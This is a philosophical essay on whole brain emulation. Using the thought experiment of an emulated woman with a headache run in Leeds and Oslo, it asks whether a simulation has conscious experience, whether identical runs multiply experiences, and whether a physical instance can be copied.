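# How Many Emulations Conscious Experience Requires, and Whether a Physical Instance Can Be Copied

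## The two questions and the terms they need

Whole brain emulation is the proposal to build a computer model of a particular person's brain, accurate enough to pass through the same sequence of states as the brain would. The model would be software, so it could be run more than once. Would running it produce any experience? Would a second, identical run produce any more? Would any of the runs be the person whose brain was modeled? Philosophers used to pose these puzzles in terms of duplicated brains and teleporters.

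An emulation is a simulation that reproduces how the brain's states follow one another. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish the two terms more sharply, using "simulation" for models that match a brain's outputs but not necessarily the internal causes of those outputs. In their example, a language model trained on somebody's diary may imitate the diarist's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it will most likely make one up. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there is none. Their definition doesn't mention consciousness, a subject they deliberately leave out. They found meaningful progress only in small organisms such as worms and flies, with mouse and human emulation still at the proof-of-concept stage. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, adds that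 nobody has yet uploaded even a fly.

### Ada's headache

Suppose a laboratory has scanned the brain of a woman named Ada and built an emulation of it inside a simulated room. Ada survives the scan, which is an idealisation, because present methods of mapping a brain down to its synapses require slicing up a dead brain. The program is deterministic, so the same starting state and inputs always lead to the same sequence of states. It covers ten minutes in which the emulated Ada sits in the room with a headache.

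The laboratory first runs the program once, on a machine in Leeds. Next it runs the program on two machines, one in Leeds and one in Oslo, from the same starting state and with the same inputs. The two runs go through the same states in the same order, which is what it means to run in lockstep. Finally, when the ten minutes are up, the laboratory lets both runs continue but makes a telephone ring only in the Oslo room. From then on the runs diverge, because in the Oslo run the emulated woman gets up to answer, while in the Leeds run she goes on rubbing her temples.

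Two published papers use closely related set-ups. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, imagines two identical deterministic computers, each running a mind together with the virtual reality it inhabits. Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, imagines emulating one terminally ill young woman, Alice, many times over, in parallel or one after another, and asks what the extra lives are worth. Kent adds that an emulation that needs random inputs can still be deterministic, because the programmers can draw the inputs from a list prepared in advance and use the same list for every run.

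Ada's case raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The counting question is how the number of runs affects whether there is a headache at all, and how much headache there is. The identity question is whether the original Ada, or any one of the runs, has an identity that the others lack.

### Type, instance and two senses of "same"

A type is a pattern that several things can share, and its instances, which philosophers also call tokens, each exist at a particular place and time. Zuboff (1990), in *One Self*, explains the difference with the example of a bookshop that has two copies of *Huckleberry Finn* on its shelf. These are two books if we are counting copies and one if we are counting novels. If one copy were burned, the novel would still be in the shop, and if a third were printed, there would still be one novel, with one Huckleberry Finn in it. Ada's ten minutes, considered as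 a sequence of states, are a type, and the runs in Leeds and Oslo are two instances of it.

Zuboff claims that an experience is like the novel rather than the copies. This thesis is substantial and controversial, but people who reject it can still use the same vocabulary.

"Same" is ambiguous in a similar way. Two things are qualitatively identical if they are exactly alike, and numerically identical if they are one and the same thing. The lockstep runs are qualitatively identical but numerically distinct, since one is in Leeds and the other in Oslo. The question of whether both runs contain the same headache can therefore be read in two ways. If there is any headache, the runs match in how it feels. The counting question is whether there is numerically one headache or two.

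The machines in Leeds and Oslo are "exactly alike" only in that they go through the same sequence of states, which the program specifies. They will not match atom for atom. Bostrom avoids this issue at first by supposing two brains that match down to their atoms, and turns to computers only afterwards. Whether a match at the level of the program is enough depends on what determines experience.

If a copy must be numerically identical to the original, it follows trivially that nobody can copy an instance. Nothing in Oslo is numerically identical to anything in Leeds, so in that sense the Leeds run could never have a copy. The same is true of any physical object. Knight (2025), in *The Incompatibility of Special Relativity and Conscious State Duplication*, points out that anyone who already thinks the same person can have the same conscious state only in a numerically identical physical system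 needs no further argument for uncopiability. Knight's own argument is meant to reach that conclusion without the assumption, and the identity question is interesting only if it concerns more than the sense in which no physical object can be copied.

### What supervenience and computationalism leave open

Experience supervenes on the physical if there can be no difference in experience without a physical difference. Most people who take emulation seriously accept this, but it doesn't settle how many experiences two matching runs produce. Suppose that the Leeds run, on its own, would give rise to a dull ache behind the left eye. The Oslo run on its own, being alike in every respect that matters, would then give rise to the same kind of ache. Running both machines is physically different from running only one, so supervenience allows the number of aches to differ, but it doesn't require this.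 As Bostrom observes, someone who accepts supervenience still has to work out whether two matching systems ground two experiences or a single experience whose physical basis exists twice.

Knight uses "supervenience" for the stronger claim that some physical state smaller than the whole universe is sufficient by itself to create a given person's conscious state. Someone could accept that experience never varies without some physical variation and still doubt that the state of Ada's brain, apart from its surroundings, is enough to produce one of her experiences.

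Computationalism is the view that running the right computation suffices for experience, whatever the machine is made of. Bostrom assumes a weak form of it, that a sufficiently powerful digital computer running a suitable program would in fact have experiences, whether or not this is a necessary truth. Running a computation requires implementation, which is the relation between a physical system and an abstract computation that the system really carries out. A heap of faulty components that went through the states of Ada's program by pure luck would arguably not be implementing it.

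Computationalism alone does not settle how many experiences occur when the same computation runs twice. Even if each run is enough for a headache, it doesn't follow that two runs produce two headaches. Either of two copies of *Huckleberry Finn* is enough for the novel to be in a shop, but the two copies are not two novels. Getting a number requires a further premise about whether experiences are counted like copies or like novels. Bostrom calls the thesis that two identical conscious brains have two numerically distinct experiences Duplication, and he calls its denial Unification. The answer need not be a whole number, either. Bostrom argues that a computer built from unreliable parts might support a fraction of an experience. "Measure" is a general name for a weight on experiences or computations, which need not be a count of copies.

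A physicalist may suspect that this dispute is only about words, since everyone agrees on what the two machines are doing. Bostrom replies that the number of experiences bears on a decision. If starting the Oslo machine would create a second headache, we have a reason to leave it off that we would otherwise lack. But Kent notes that someone could believe that repeated runs are distinct lives, each with its own experiences, and still hold that the repetition adds nothing of value. So a person's view about whether to start the second machine is some evidence of how they count experiences, but it isn't conclusive.

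### Counting experiences and counting persons

Bostrom says that Duplication is a thesis about experiences, and he sets aside the separate question of how many persons there are. He can do this because, in the lockstep runs, we can at least describe all four combinations of one or two experiences with one or two persons.

Most people would probably say that there are two people, each with a headache. But one could also say that Ada is a single person who has two headaches at once and cannot tell, because they feel exactly alike. Kent comes close to this view. To keep his thought experiment simple, he assumes that every emulation of Alice is Alice, but he leaves open whether the repeated runs contain many sets of experiences or one. Zuboff holds that in matching brains there is one experience and one subject. The remaining option is that two persons share numerically one experience, which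 sounds very odd. Someone could reach this view by counting persons by their bodies or machines and experiences by their patterns, and Bostrom mentions it as a view one might hold.

Knight would rule out that last combination, on the ground that a conscious state always belongs to some particular person and cannot belong to two. On this principle, two persons would require two experiences, though one person could still have two. The principle needs its own defence, since it does not follow from supervenience or from computationalism.

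Even a count of persons does not answer the identity question. If we were certain that the single run in Leeds contained exactly one headache and exactly one person suffering it, we still would not know whether that person was Ada. Kent notes that an emulation might reproduce everything about how a brain functions without being conscious, and that it might be conscious without being the person whose brain the laboratory scanned. Knowing that no emulation could ever be Ada would likewise leave us uncertain whether the two machines contain no headache, one, or two.

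A run might be Ada if it has psychological continuity with her, meaning that it begins with her memories and character and continues her thoughts from there. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that nothing beyond this kind of connection is needed. His opponents believe in a further fact about who someone is, which no physical or psychological description determines. Knight uses the term "transtemporal identity" for being the same subject of experience from one moment to the next. For example, the Ada who reaches for an aspirin is the same subject who will feel the relief.

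Divergence changes which of the questions is hard. While the runs are in lockstep, whatever happens in Leeds also happens in Oslo, so there is little pressure to say which run is Ada, and the difficulty is how to count the experiences. Once the telephone rings in only one run, there are plainly two different contents of experience, and the hard question is what Ada hears next if she was present in both runs a moment earlier. Knight's argument depends on this question. He grants that it would be strange for one person to undergo the same experience in two places, but he finds no contradiction in it until the copies diverge.

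### Four positions

The counting question has a third, less familiar answer besides Duplication and Unification. On this view, an experience belongs to all the computations that pass through the relevant state, wherever they occur, rather than to any single run, and starting another machine does not create it. The table lists these three views alongside Knight's, which concerns identity.

| Position | One run | Two runs in lockstep | After the telephone rings |
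|---|---|---|---|
| One run suffices and each adds an experience (Bostrom) | One headache | Two headaches, exactly alike | Two experiences that now differ in content |
| Identical runs share one experience (Zuboff) | One headache | One headache, occurring in both machines | Two unconnected contents, both had by one subject |
| Experience belongs to many computations at once | A headache, but not one that belongs to this run in particular | No new headache, though its measure might change | The computations divide into those with ringing and those without, each group with its own measure |
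| An instance cannot be copied (Knight) | If there is a headache, it is not Ada's | Neither run is Ada, though supposing that both are is not yet contradictory | Supposing that both are Ada leads to a contradiction |

Knight's position answers a different question from the others, so it can be combined with some of them. He allows that software might produce conscious states, provided that they are not the states of a person who persists through time. Someone could therefore agree with Bostrom that the lockstep stage contains two headaches and with Knight that neither is Ada's. Bare Unification also fits with Knight's conclusion, since the two machines might share a single headache that isn't hers. Zuboff's full view does not fit, because it goes beyond Unification and makes Ada the subject in both Leeds and Oslo, before and after the telephone rings. Knight's conclusion does not depend on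 any particular explanation of why copying should fail. He suggests as one possibility the no-cloning theorem, the result in quantum mechanics that no physical process can make a perfect copy of an arbitrary unknown quantum state. That explanation would apply only if Ada's experience depends on her brain's quantum state.

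## Whether a single simulation can have experience

Counting headaches is pointless unless a single run of Ada's program can produce one. Bostrom assumes it can. The best-known argument for this assumption comes from the philosopher David Chalmers and starts with a living brain.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) defends a principle he calls organizational invariance. If a system has conscious experiences, then any system with the same functional organization, described finely enough, has experiences exactly like them, whatever it is made of. A functional organization consists of components, the possible states of each, and rules for how each component's next state depends on the previous states of all the components and on external inputs. The description is fine enough when it determines everything the system is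 disposed to do, and Chalmers thinks the level of neurons is probably fine enough for a brain.

Chalmers defends the principle by supposing that it is false. In that case, there could be a machine, Robot, with the same functional organization as Chalmers but with silicon chips in place of neurons and no experience. Chalmers imagines himself at a basketball game, surrounded by noise and bright uniforms, with a throbbing headache.

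1. Engineers replace one of his neurons with a chip that does the same job. Converters turn the chemical and electrical signals around it into digital ones and back.
2. They replace the neuron next to it and remove the converters between the two chips, which can now communicate directly. They carry on like this until no neurons remain and the system is a copy of Robot.
3. The functional organization never changes, so every system in the series behaves exactly as Chalmers would.
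4. There is vivid experience at the start and none at the end. Either it vanishes at the replacement of a single neuron, or it fades over many replacements.
5. If it vanished all at once, someone could switch a whole field of experience on and off by swapping one neuron with its chip. The laws of nature would contain a jump unlike any we know of, at an arbitrary point.
6. If it faded, there would be a system halfway along, Joe, who has only the mildest twinge where Chalmers has a throbbing headache. Joe would still complain about the throbbing, and in a functional sense he would believe his own complaint. He would be rational and attentive, yet wrong about nearly everything he felt, with no way of finding out.
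7. Both outcomes are implausible, so Robot probably has experience after all.

Chalmers grants that Joe could be this badly mistaken without contradiction, so he doesn't offer the argument as a proof. He claims we have good reason to think that consciousness and judgment don't diverge in this way in the actual world.

The philosopher Ned Block objects that Joe obviously has something wrong with him, because his introspection is malfunctioning. Chalmers counts Joe as healthy because his functional organization matches a healthy person's, but the dispute is about whether that organization is all that matters. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, reports this objection with some sympathy, though he wouldn't be surprised if someone found a way around it.

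Mogensen's own objection is that the headache might neither vanish suddenly nor fade. Suppose that a throbbing headache is a particular pattern of activity across a whole brain, and that only neural tissue can have it, much as only H₂O can be water. The overall pattern stays the same as the chips go in, but it becomes less and less clear whether it is still a pattern of *brain* activity, since there is no exact number of chips at which a brain stops being a brain. Halfway along, it is therefore indeterminate whether Joe has the original headache, but he definitely has no other. He never has a faint twinge that he mistakes for a throb, and no particular replacement can truly be said to end the headache.

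This way out depends on two assumptions that Mogensen himself describes as controversial: that it can be vague whether a system is conscious at all, and that experiences correspond to patterns across the whole brain. The first seems especially hard to accept for pain. It is difficult to imagine there being no fact of the matter about whether somebody has a throbbing headache. But people who already think that consciousness is biological may well find this easier to believe than that Robot is conscious, and Chalmers's argument gives them no decisive reason to change their minds. (Bostrom has a different account of Joe, on which his experience keeps its quality but there is less of it.)

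Even if the argument succeeds, it applies only to a machine with a separate chip for each neuron, wired as the neurons were. The machine in Leeds instead stores the states of Ada's neurons as numbers in memory, and a processor fetches them, works out their next values and writes them back. One could try to extend the series past Robot by letting one processor take over the work of two neighbouring chips, then three, until it runs everything from memory. If the headache disappeared somewhere along the way, Chalmers's dilemma would arise again. But this extension preserves the functional organization only if numbers in memory count as components with their own states, which many opponents of simulated consciousness would deny.

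### What a simulation has to reproduce

Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, try to say exactly when a simulation has the same organization as the brain it simulates. They argue that the machine needs more than states an observer can interpret as standing for the brain's, because an ingenious observer can interpret almost anything as almost anything. The machine must also make the right transitions, including those it would have made if the inputs had been different or someone had interfered with it. Finally, the states must be the machine's own, meaning that the differences between them affect what the machine does next, whether or not anybody has labelled them. They call a relation that meets all these requirements intrinsic realization.

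Part of the requirement is easy to write down. Let $h$ be a one-to-one translation of the brain's states into the machine's, and let $\Delta(s,a)$ be the state that follows $s$ when someone intervenes in way $a$. If $a'$ is the matching intervention on the machine, then

$$h(\Delta_B(s,a)) = \Delta_M(h(s),a').$$

Disturbing the brain and then translating its state into the machine's must give the same result as translating first and then disturbing the machine. This applies to interventions on internal parts as well as to ordinary inputs. If the body or its surroundings help determine the experience, the simulation must include them too.

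Kanai and Ma illustrate the requirement with a tiny system that has two binary variables, $x$ and $y$, and a binary input. At each step, $x$ takes the old value of $y$, and $y$ becomes 1 if exactly one of the old $x$ and the input was 1. Only $x$ is visible from outside, as the system's output. If everything starts at 0 and the input stays at 0, the output stays at 0. But if someone sets $y$ to 1 once, the next outputs are 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. A computer that keeps $x$ and $y$ in two registers responds the same way when someone changes the $y$ register, so it realizes the mechanism. A lookup table listing the correct output for every possible series of inputs gives the same outputs, but it fails the test because it has no part corresponding to $y$ that someone could change to produce this effect.

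A program on an ordinary computer might meet this standard. The standard does not rule out numbers in memory, as long as changing a number affects what happens next in the same way as changing the neuron it represents would.

Kanai and Ma consider the most familiar objection, that a simulated headache presumably hurts nobody, just as a simulated storm wets nobody. They agree that the computer stays dry. But simulated water can still dissolve simulated salt or make a simulated body float, so it keeps some of water's causal roles without being water. Other things consist entirely of their causal role, so a simulated pocket calculator really does add. Calling a headache simulated therefore doesn't settle whether it hurts, which depends on whether a headache is more like wetness or more like addition.

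Kanai and Ma also prove that if a conscious property depends only on intrinsic organization, and a machine has the same intrinsic organization as a brain, then the machine has that property if the brain does. The proof takes only a few lines because, as they acknowledge, the conclusion follows almost directly from the premises and definitions. They don't claim to have shown that consciousness depends only on organization, or that any ordinary computer would meet the condition for a human brain. They do show that "it feels nothing" doesn't follow from "it's a simulation" alone. A critic has to name something that the simulation leaves out and explain why experience needs it.

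### Simulating a brain and duplicating one

The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that a machine with a mind would need internal causal powers equivalent to those of a brain, and that simulating the brain doesn't supply them. He noted that water pipes or wind machines could have the brain's organization, and he thought it absurd that they would be conscious. Chalmers replies that it seems just as odd that a hundred billion neurons should produce consciousness, and yet they do. According to Özkural's *What Is It Like to Be a Brain Simulation?* (2018), Searle held that experience would slowly vanish during gradual replacement, which is one of the options Chalmers finds implausible.

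Özkural takes a middle position. He thinks a simulation would probably have experience, but with a different "texture", much as a digital transfer of a film keeps the information in another medium. The simulated person wouldn't notice, because her memories would have the new texture too. His argument relies on the idea that every physical system has some experience, which few of the other writers here would accept.

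Searle never says clearly which causal powers he means. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* points out that he can't mean all of them, since a machine with all the causal powers of a Chinese speaker's brain would be an exact copy of it, memories included, and nobody needs those particular memories to understand Chinese. The paper proposes using a scientific model to determine which properties and processes are relevant. A simulation only needs states that map onto the model's mathematics, while a duplicate must have the kinds of properties the model describes, and those properties must change through the same kinds of processes.

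The paper's main illustration is a simple model of a forest fire on a grid. Each cell is empty, contains a tree or contains a burning tree, and a tree next to a burning one catches fire at the next step. A laptop can simulate this without anything burning. Students could also follow the rules by hand with candles on a chessboard. The flames would be real, but the fire would spread only because the students lit each new candle. If they instead laid out matches close enough to ignite one another, heat would spread the fire as it does in a forest, so the board of matches counts as a duplicate relative to the model.

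The paper then applies the same reasoning to a 2008 model of part of the mammalian brain by Eugene Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman, with a million neurons and half a billion synapses. It arrives at six criteria for a duplicate brain:

1. It contains vast numbers of parts with the measurable properties of neurons, such as capacitance and voltage, and vast numbers with those of synapses.
2. The neuron-like parts have spiking potentials.
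3. The dynamics depend on the transport of ions.
4. Dopamine and enzymes mediate the activity of the synapse-like parts.
5. The synapse-like parts have both short-term and long-term plasticity.
6. The neuron-like and synapse-like parts have the right connections to one another.

Most of these criteria are each met by some existing device, but no device comes close to meeting all of them. An ordinary computer running Ada's program wouldn't qualify, and neither would Chalmers's Robot, which has no dopamine or ion channels.

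It doesn't follow that either of them would lack a headache. The criteria come from one model, which the paper uses only as an example, and a different model would yield different criteria. An artificial heart, for instance, duplicates a heart's pumping of blood, although it contains no heart cells. To exclude Ada's emulation, Searle's side would have to show that a headache depends on the chemistry in some way beyond its effect on how neurons signal to one another. Kanai and Ma accept that a digital simulation would fail if someone showed this, but nobody has done so in these arguments.

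The more worrying claim for defenders of emulation is that a digital computer doesn't duplicate even the *computations* in a network of neurons. In a suitable analog chip, a stronger activation is a larger amount of some physical quantity, such as a voltage. A digital computer typically encodes an activation as a number using 32 capacitors, and when that number goes up by half, no voltage goes up by half. Convention determines which number a given pattern of charges represents. The capacitors for two connected neurons are also in no more causal contact than those for two unconnected ones.

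The point about convention doesn't seem very strong. Convention determines what we call a pattern of charges, but not what the machine will do with it, and a different pattern would have led to different results whatever we called it. The point about causal contact is harder to dismiss because it concerns how the machine works.

### The causal structure of the hardware

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi originated, makes this kind of contact central to consciousness. Roughly, a set of physical parts is integrated to the extent that its present state constrains its own past and future beyond what the parts would do separately. Φ is the theory's measure of the resulting structure. Where candidate sets overlap, only the one with the greatest integration counts as conscious. Defenders of the theory apply this to a computer's physical components, whatever program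 they are running.

Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, applied the theory to pairs of systems built from simple on-off units, in which one system was a basic stored-program computer simulating the other. The two were functionally equivalent, but according to the theory their experience was not equivalent, and this result did not depend on what the simulated system was for. Findlay and colleagues conclude that, if the theory is correct, a computer could simulate our behaviour, possibly even by simulating our neurons, without having our experiences.

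On this view, the machine in Leeds as a whole is probably not a single conscious thing. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) says that a computer would likely divide into many parts with no meaningful causal structure, whatever software it runs. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) leaves slightly more room for experience, concluding that a computer emulating human functions would experience nothing, or at least nothing resembling our experience in quantity and quality. Parts of the hardware might have faint experiences, but none would be a headache.

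According to the theory, a silicon brain would also be conscious if its causal structure were very similar to a natural brain's. The theory's defenders could therefore agree with Chalmers that Robot has a headache, if the chips interact as the neurons did, and still deny that the program in Leeds has one. They would have to say that the headache disappears at some point in the continued series, as one processor takes over from more and more chips. It might disappear suddenly, since the set of parts with the greatest integration could change from one step to the next. But the theory would explain why it disappeared at that step, which somewhat weakens Chalmers's objection that any such point would be arbitrary.

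Kanai and Ma agree that the structure relevant to consciousness must belong to the system itself, but they question how defenders of the theory identify it. They argue that treating individual hardware elements as the basic units is a choice made from outside the system, and that some combination of elements might better capture the machine's own organization. They also don't assume that only one level of a system can be conscious. On their view, a simulated brain with the right organization at its own, coarser level could have experience there, whatever the transistors are doing. They conclude that the verdict on simulation depends on the rule of the single greatest integration, but they don't say the rule is wrong.

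Asking the emulated Ada won't help decide between the theories, because she would report her headache in the same words under either. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) suggests that the answer will depend on which theory better explains human consciousness. That is reasonable, but functional organization and physical causal structure normally go together in human brains, so evidence favouring one theory over the other will be hard to get.

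### Whether a moment of experience can be spread over time

Bennett (2026), in *A Mind Cannot Be Smeared Across Time*, raises a different worry, about the timing of a computer's work. Ada seems to feel her headache's throbbing and its location behind her left eye at the same time. Many neurons in her brain are active together, but a single processor has to carry out its operations one after another.

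Suppose, to keep things simple, that the headache has just these two ingredients. Let $p$ mean that the processor is working on the throb, and let $q$ mean that it is working on the location. The processor alternates between them:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p$: working on the throb | yes | no | yes | no |
| $q$: working on the location | no | yes | no | yes |
| $p$ and $q$ together | no | no | no | no |

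Suppose also that a moment of experience lasts for two steps. Every window of two neighbouring steps contains one at which $p$ is true and one at which $q$ is true. But $p$ and $q are never true at the same step, so a longer window wouldn't help. If we write $\Diamond p$ for "$p$ is true at some step in the window", then $\Diamond(p \wedge q)$ always implies $\Diamond p \wedge \Diamond q$, but the reverse implication fails here.

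Bennett proves this in general. He also proves that if an experience requires $n$ contributors to be active at the same time, and the hardware can have at most $c$ of them active at once, with $c$ smaller than $n$, then the requirement is never met, even if every contributor is active at some point. These are results about logic and scheduling, and Bennett needs a further premise to connect them with consciousness.

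He sets out two rival postulates. Under Chord, a moment of experience occurs only if all its ingredients are true together at some step within the window, like the notes of a chord. Under Arpeggio, each ingredient must occur somewhere in the window, but they need not all be true at once, as with the notes of a melody. If Chord is correct and Ada's headache needs both contributors at once, a strictly sequential processor can't produce it, though it still might if Arpeggio is correct.

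Bennett prefers Chord as a working hypothesis and cites three kinds of evidence from neuroscience. When people consciously see a briefly shown stimulus, activity in distant areas of the cortex becomes synchronized, even where local activity is much the same as when they miss the stimulus. In deep sleep, the brain's response to a magnetic pulse stays local instead of spreading. And measures of how widely and variably the brain responds to such pulses track the level of consciousness across sleep, anaesthesia and brain injury. He says these findings do "not prove Chord". They compare only brains, which work in parallel, so they suggest that coordination matters but don't show what would happen if a sequential machine reproduced the same coordination in simulated time.

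The objection also depends on what counts as an ingredient. In the table, $p$ is true only while the processor is processing the throb. But if $p$ means that the memory holds the value for the throb, it stays true while the processor processes the location, so both ingredients can be true together even on a single processor. Bennett notes that the gap closes when ingredients persist within the window. Using his theorem against Ada's emulation therefore requires both Chord and a reason why stored values don't count. Bennett adds that real machines are never perfectly sequential, which leaves open what physical scale of simultaneous activity would matter.

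### Whether more copies would help

Adding a second machine in Oslo would not answer most of these objections. If the Leeds computer lacks the causal powers of a brain, so does an identical computer in Oslo, and two machines without ion transport are no closer to being a duplicate brain than one is. The second machine also makes no difference under integrated information theory, because the two machines don't affect each other, so the pair has no integrated structure that the machines lack separately.

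Under Bennett's argument, a second copy might seem to help if the two runs are out of step. If they run in lockstep, it doesn't help, because both processors work on the throb and then both work on the location. But suppose Oslo starts one step late. From then on, whenever one machine is working on the throb, the other is working on the location. If we treat the pair as a single system, both ingredients are true at the same time, as Chord requires.

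This is a loophole in the wording. By the same reasoning, a throb in one person's head and a location in a stranger's would meet the requirement, but nobody thinks they add up to a headache. Chord is also only a necessary condition. Bennett's fuller view is that the ingredients must act on one another, which they don't do across two separate runs. Having more processors work together on the same run would address his objection.

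Doubt about whether a simulation can have experience doesn't support the claim that experience needs many simulations. If a single run leaves out something essential, a thousand identical runs leave it out too. Someone who is unsure whether the run in Leeds produces a headache shouldn't become more confident when the laboratory starts an identical run in Oslo. The view that experience belongs to many computations together needs a separate argument.

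## The view that every identical run adds an experience

Bostrom thinks that if one run of Ada's program is enough for a headache, starting the machine in Oslo creates a second headache that feels exactly like the first. He offers four arguments for this thesis, called Duplication, and none depends on the details of how brains or computers work. He described his grounds as "ethical and epistemological" in the abstract of an early draft, though he also appeals to direct intuition.

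### Copying a brain in pain

Suppose somebody is thinking about making a copy of a brain that is in severe pain. Bostrom argues roughly as follows:

1. If making the copy did not increase the amount of painful experience, there would be no objection to making it, at least as far as pain is concerned.
2. There is a strong objection of this kind to making it.
3. So making the copy increases the amount of painful experience.

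The argument also applies to brains that already exist. If a torturer puts Ada's brain into exactly the same state as another tortured brain, Unification implies that he adds no pain, because the same pain would exist anyway. Bostrom finds it far-fetched that torturing someone could be any less wrong because an exact copy of the resulting brain state exists elsewhere.

This argument infers a metaphysical claim from an ethical one, and the ethical claim is less secure than it looks. In any realistic case the copy would soon diverge from the original, and then even Unification would imply a new painful experience. To test the second premise, we have to imagine that the two brains stay in identical states until the pain is over. Our intuitions about cruelty come from victims who are never exactly alike, so it isn't clear how far we should trust those intuitions here. Some people reject the premise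 outright. *the ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds* discusses an "Ignore-Copies" view, which is supported by the argument that there is no well-defined number of physical copies of a conscious experience.

One can also resist Bostrom's argument by accepting that making the copy is wrong but explaining the wrongness differently. If two persons could share numerically one experience, the torturer might wrong Ada by making her one of the people who have the pain, even though he adds no pain to the world. Bostrom's first premise concerns only the amount of pain, so it doesn't rule this out. Someone who doesn't mind whether the Oslo machine runs doesn't have to believe in Unification either, because they can distinguish the number of experiences from their worth, as Kent and a commenter on *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* do.

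### If every brain state already exists

Bostrom strengthens the ethical case by considering an infinite universe:

1. Space is infinite and contains infinitely many galaxies and planets.
2. Random physical processes have some chance, however small, of producing a human brain in any possible state.
3. So every possible human brain state almost certainly exists somewhere, whatever we do.
4. Under Unification, a further instance of a state that already exists adds no experience.
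5. So under Unification we cannot cause pain, pleasure or any other experience.
6. But we can influence what experiences there are, even if the universe is infinite.
7. So Unification is false.

The third step uses probability. If each region of space independently has a chance $p$ of containing a certain brain state, the chance that none of $n$ regions contains it is $(1-p)^n$. For any $p$ above zero, however small, this chance approaches zero as $n$ grows.

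Nobody knows whether the first premise is true. Bostrom relied on evidence that space is flat or open, and assumed that it has the simplest overall shape. The third step also requires exact repetition. Knutzen notes in *Every History* that classical physics doesn't seem to guarantee this, because the states of matter can vary continuously. But according to at least one argument from quantum physics, a finite volume of space has only finitely many possible histories when described coarsely enough, which would make repetition certain. A computationalist doesn't need exact physical repetition, because if Ada's headache depends only on the states that her program specifies, tiny physical differences between two brains or machines don't matter.

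Duplication would restore our power to cause a headache, but an infinite universe would still seem to limit what we can change. Knutzen supposes that you help a woman named Ayumi, and that across the universe people just like you help people just like her two thirds of the time. If you had refused, Ayumi would have been worse off, but the proportion would still have been two thirds, because the laws of physics determine it. Knutzen concludes that we can make a difference locally but never to the universe as a whole, even though he treats the copies as separate individuals. Bostrom raises a related problem in *Infinite ethics*. Adding a finite amount to an infinite quantity leaves it unchanged, so it appears that nobody can change the total amount of pain.

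Someone who rejects Unification to save consequentialism will therefore need a second fix. Tarsney and Wilkinson, in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, argue that many ways of extending consequentialism to infinite worlds let us reason as if only the finite part we can affect existed. Knutzen likewise thinks that principles about promoting value should apply only within a limited part of the universe.

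A defender of Unification could use this idea and count only the distinct experiences that occur in our part of the universe. Hitting somebody's thumb would then usually add a pain to the local count, even if the same pain also occurs in a distant galaxy. The Oslo machine would still add nothing, because the headache already occurs in Leeds. Alternatively, a defender could say that a new instance increases the measure of an existing experience. Bostrom expects any such repair to be less natural than counting every copy. He may be right, but Duplication also needs a repair, so its advantage is smaller than his argument implies.

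### The charge of wishful thinking

An obvious objection to both ethical arguments is that they are wishful thinking. It would be very strange if we couldn't cause any pain, but the trouble this would make for ethics doesn't show that we can. Likewise, an infinite universe might make someone's life seem insignificant, but that isn't evidence that the universe is finite.

One reply draws on Bostrom's suggestion that the ethical and epistemological implications of Duplication might be part of its content. If by "a second headache" we partly mean something that gives us a further reason to leave the machine off, then we can legitimately consult our views about such reasons when we count headaches, without inferring an independent fact from a wish.

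Most people would say that we should leave the Oslo machine off *because* it would create a second headache. But on this defence, our having a reason to leave it off is part of what makes it true that there would be a second headache, so it is hard to see how the headache could explain the reason. Bostrom would also have little to say to someone with a different ethics. He couldn't accuse them of overlooking a headache, because they would be counting by different standards.

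A better reply seems to be that we are more certain that we can hurt people than we are of any theory about counting experiences. Knutzen, following the philosopher G. E. Moore, reasons this way against the argument that nothing we do matters in an infinite universe, holding that some step in it is more likely to be mistaken than our reasons to help people in need are to be illusory. This isn't wishful thinking, because it starts from what we have good reason to believe. But our certainty may not extend as far as Bostrom needs. We know that when a hammer hits someone's thumb, that person feels pain. Unification is consistent with this and rules out only that the pain is numerically new, which common sense may not settle.

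### Measuring the temperature of the universe

The third argument concerns evidence. Faint microwave radiation left over from the early universe fills space, at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero (2.7 K). Our measurements seem to refute a rival theory that the temperature is 3.1 K. But in *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds*, Bostrom (2002) points out a problem if the universe is so large and random that every possible observation occurs somewhere. Even if the temperature were really 3.1 K, a few people with faulty instruments or hallucinations would read 2.7 K. Both theories therefore predict that someone reads 2.7 K, so such a reading is no evidence for either. Considering only accurate readings wouldn't help, because chance fluctuations would also create places where the radiation really was 2.7 K.

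Bostrom's solution is to describe the evidence as the fact that *we* read 2.7 K. His Self-Sampling Assumption proposes that observers should reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in some suitable class. The principle concerns how confident we should be that we are in a certain position, given the fraction of observers who are in it. He doesn't mean that we were actually assigned to our bodies at random.

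An example with invented numbers shows why copies matter. Suppose that a million observers measure the radiation. All but ten read the true temperature, either 2.7 K or 3.1 K, and the other ten read the wrong one of the two. Suppose also that there are exactly five possible experiences of reading 2.7 K and five of reading 3.1 K, counting experiences as different if they differ in any detail. Whichever theory is true, each of these ten experiences occurs in at least one observer.

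| | If the temperature is 2.7 K | If the temperature is 3.1 K |
|---|---|---|
| Observers who read 2.7 K | 999,990 | 10 |
| Observers who read 3.1 K | 10 | 999,990 |
| Distinct experiences of reading 2.7 K, under Unification | 5 | 5 |
| Distinct experiences of reading 3.1 K, under Unification | 5 | 5 |

Under Duplication, each observer has a separate experience. The chance that a randomly chosen one is of reading 2.7 K is 0.99999 if the first theory is true and 0.00001 if the second is. If we began by thinking the theories equally likely, our reading of 2.7 K should make us 99.999% confident of the first:

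$$\frac{0.99999 \times 0.5}{0.99999 \times 0.5 + 0.00001 \times 0.5} = 0.99999.$$

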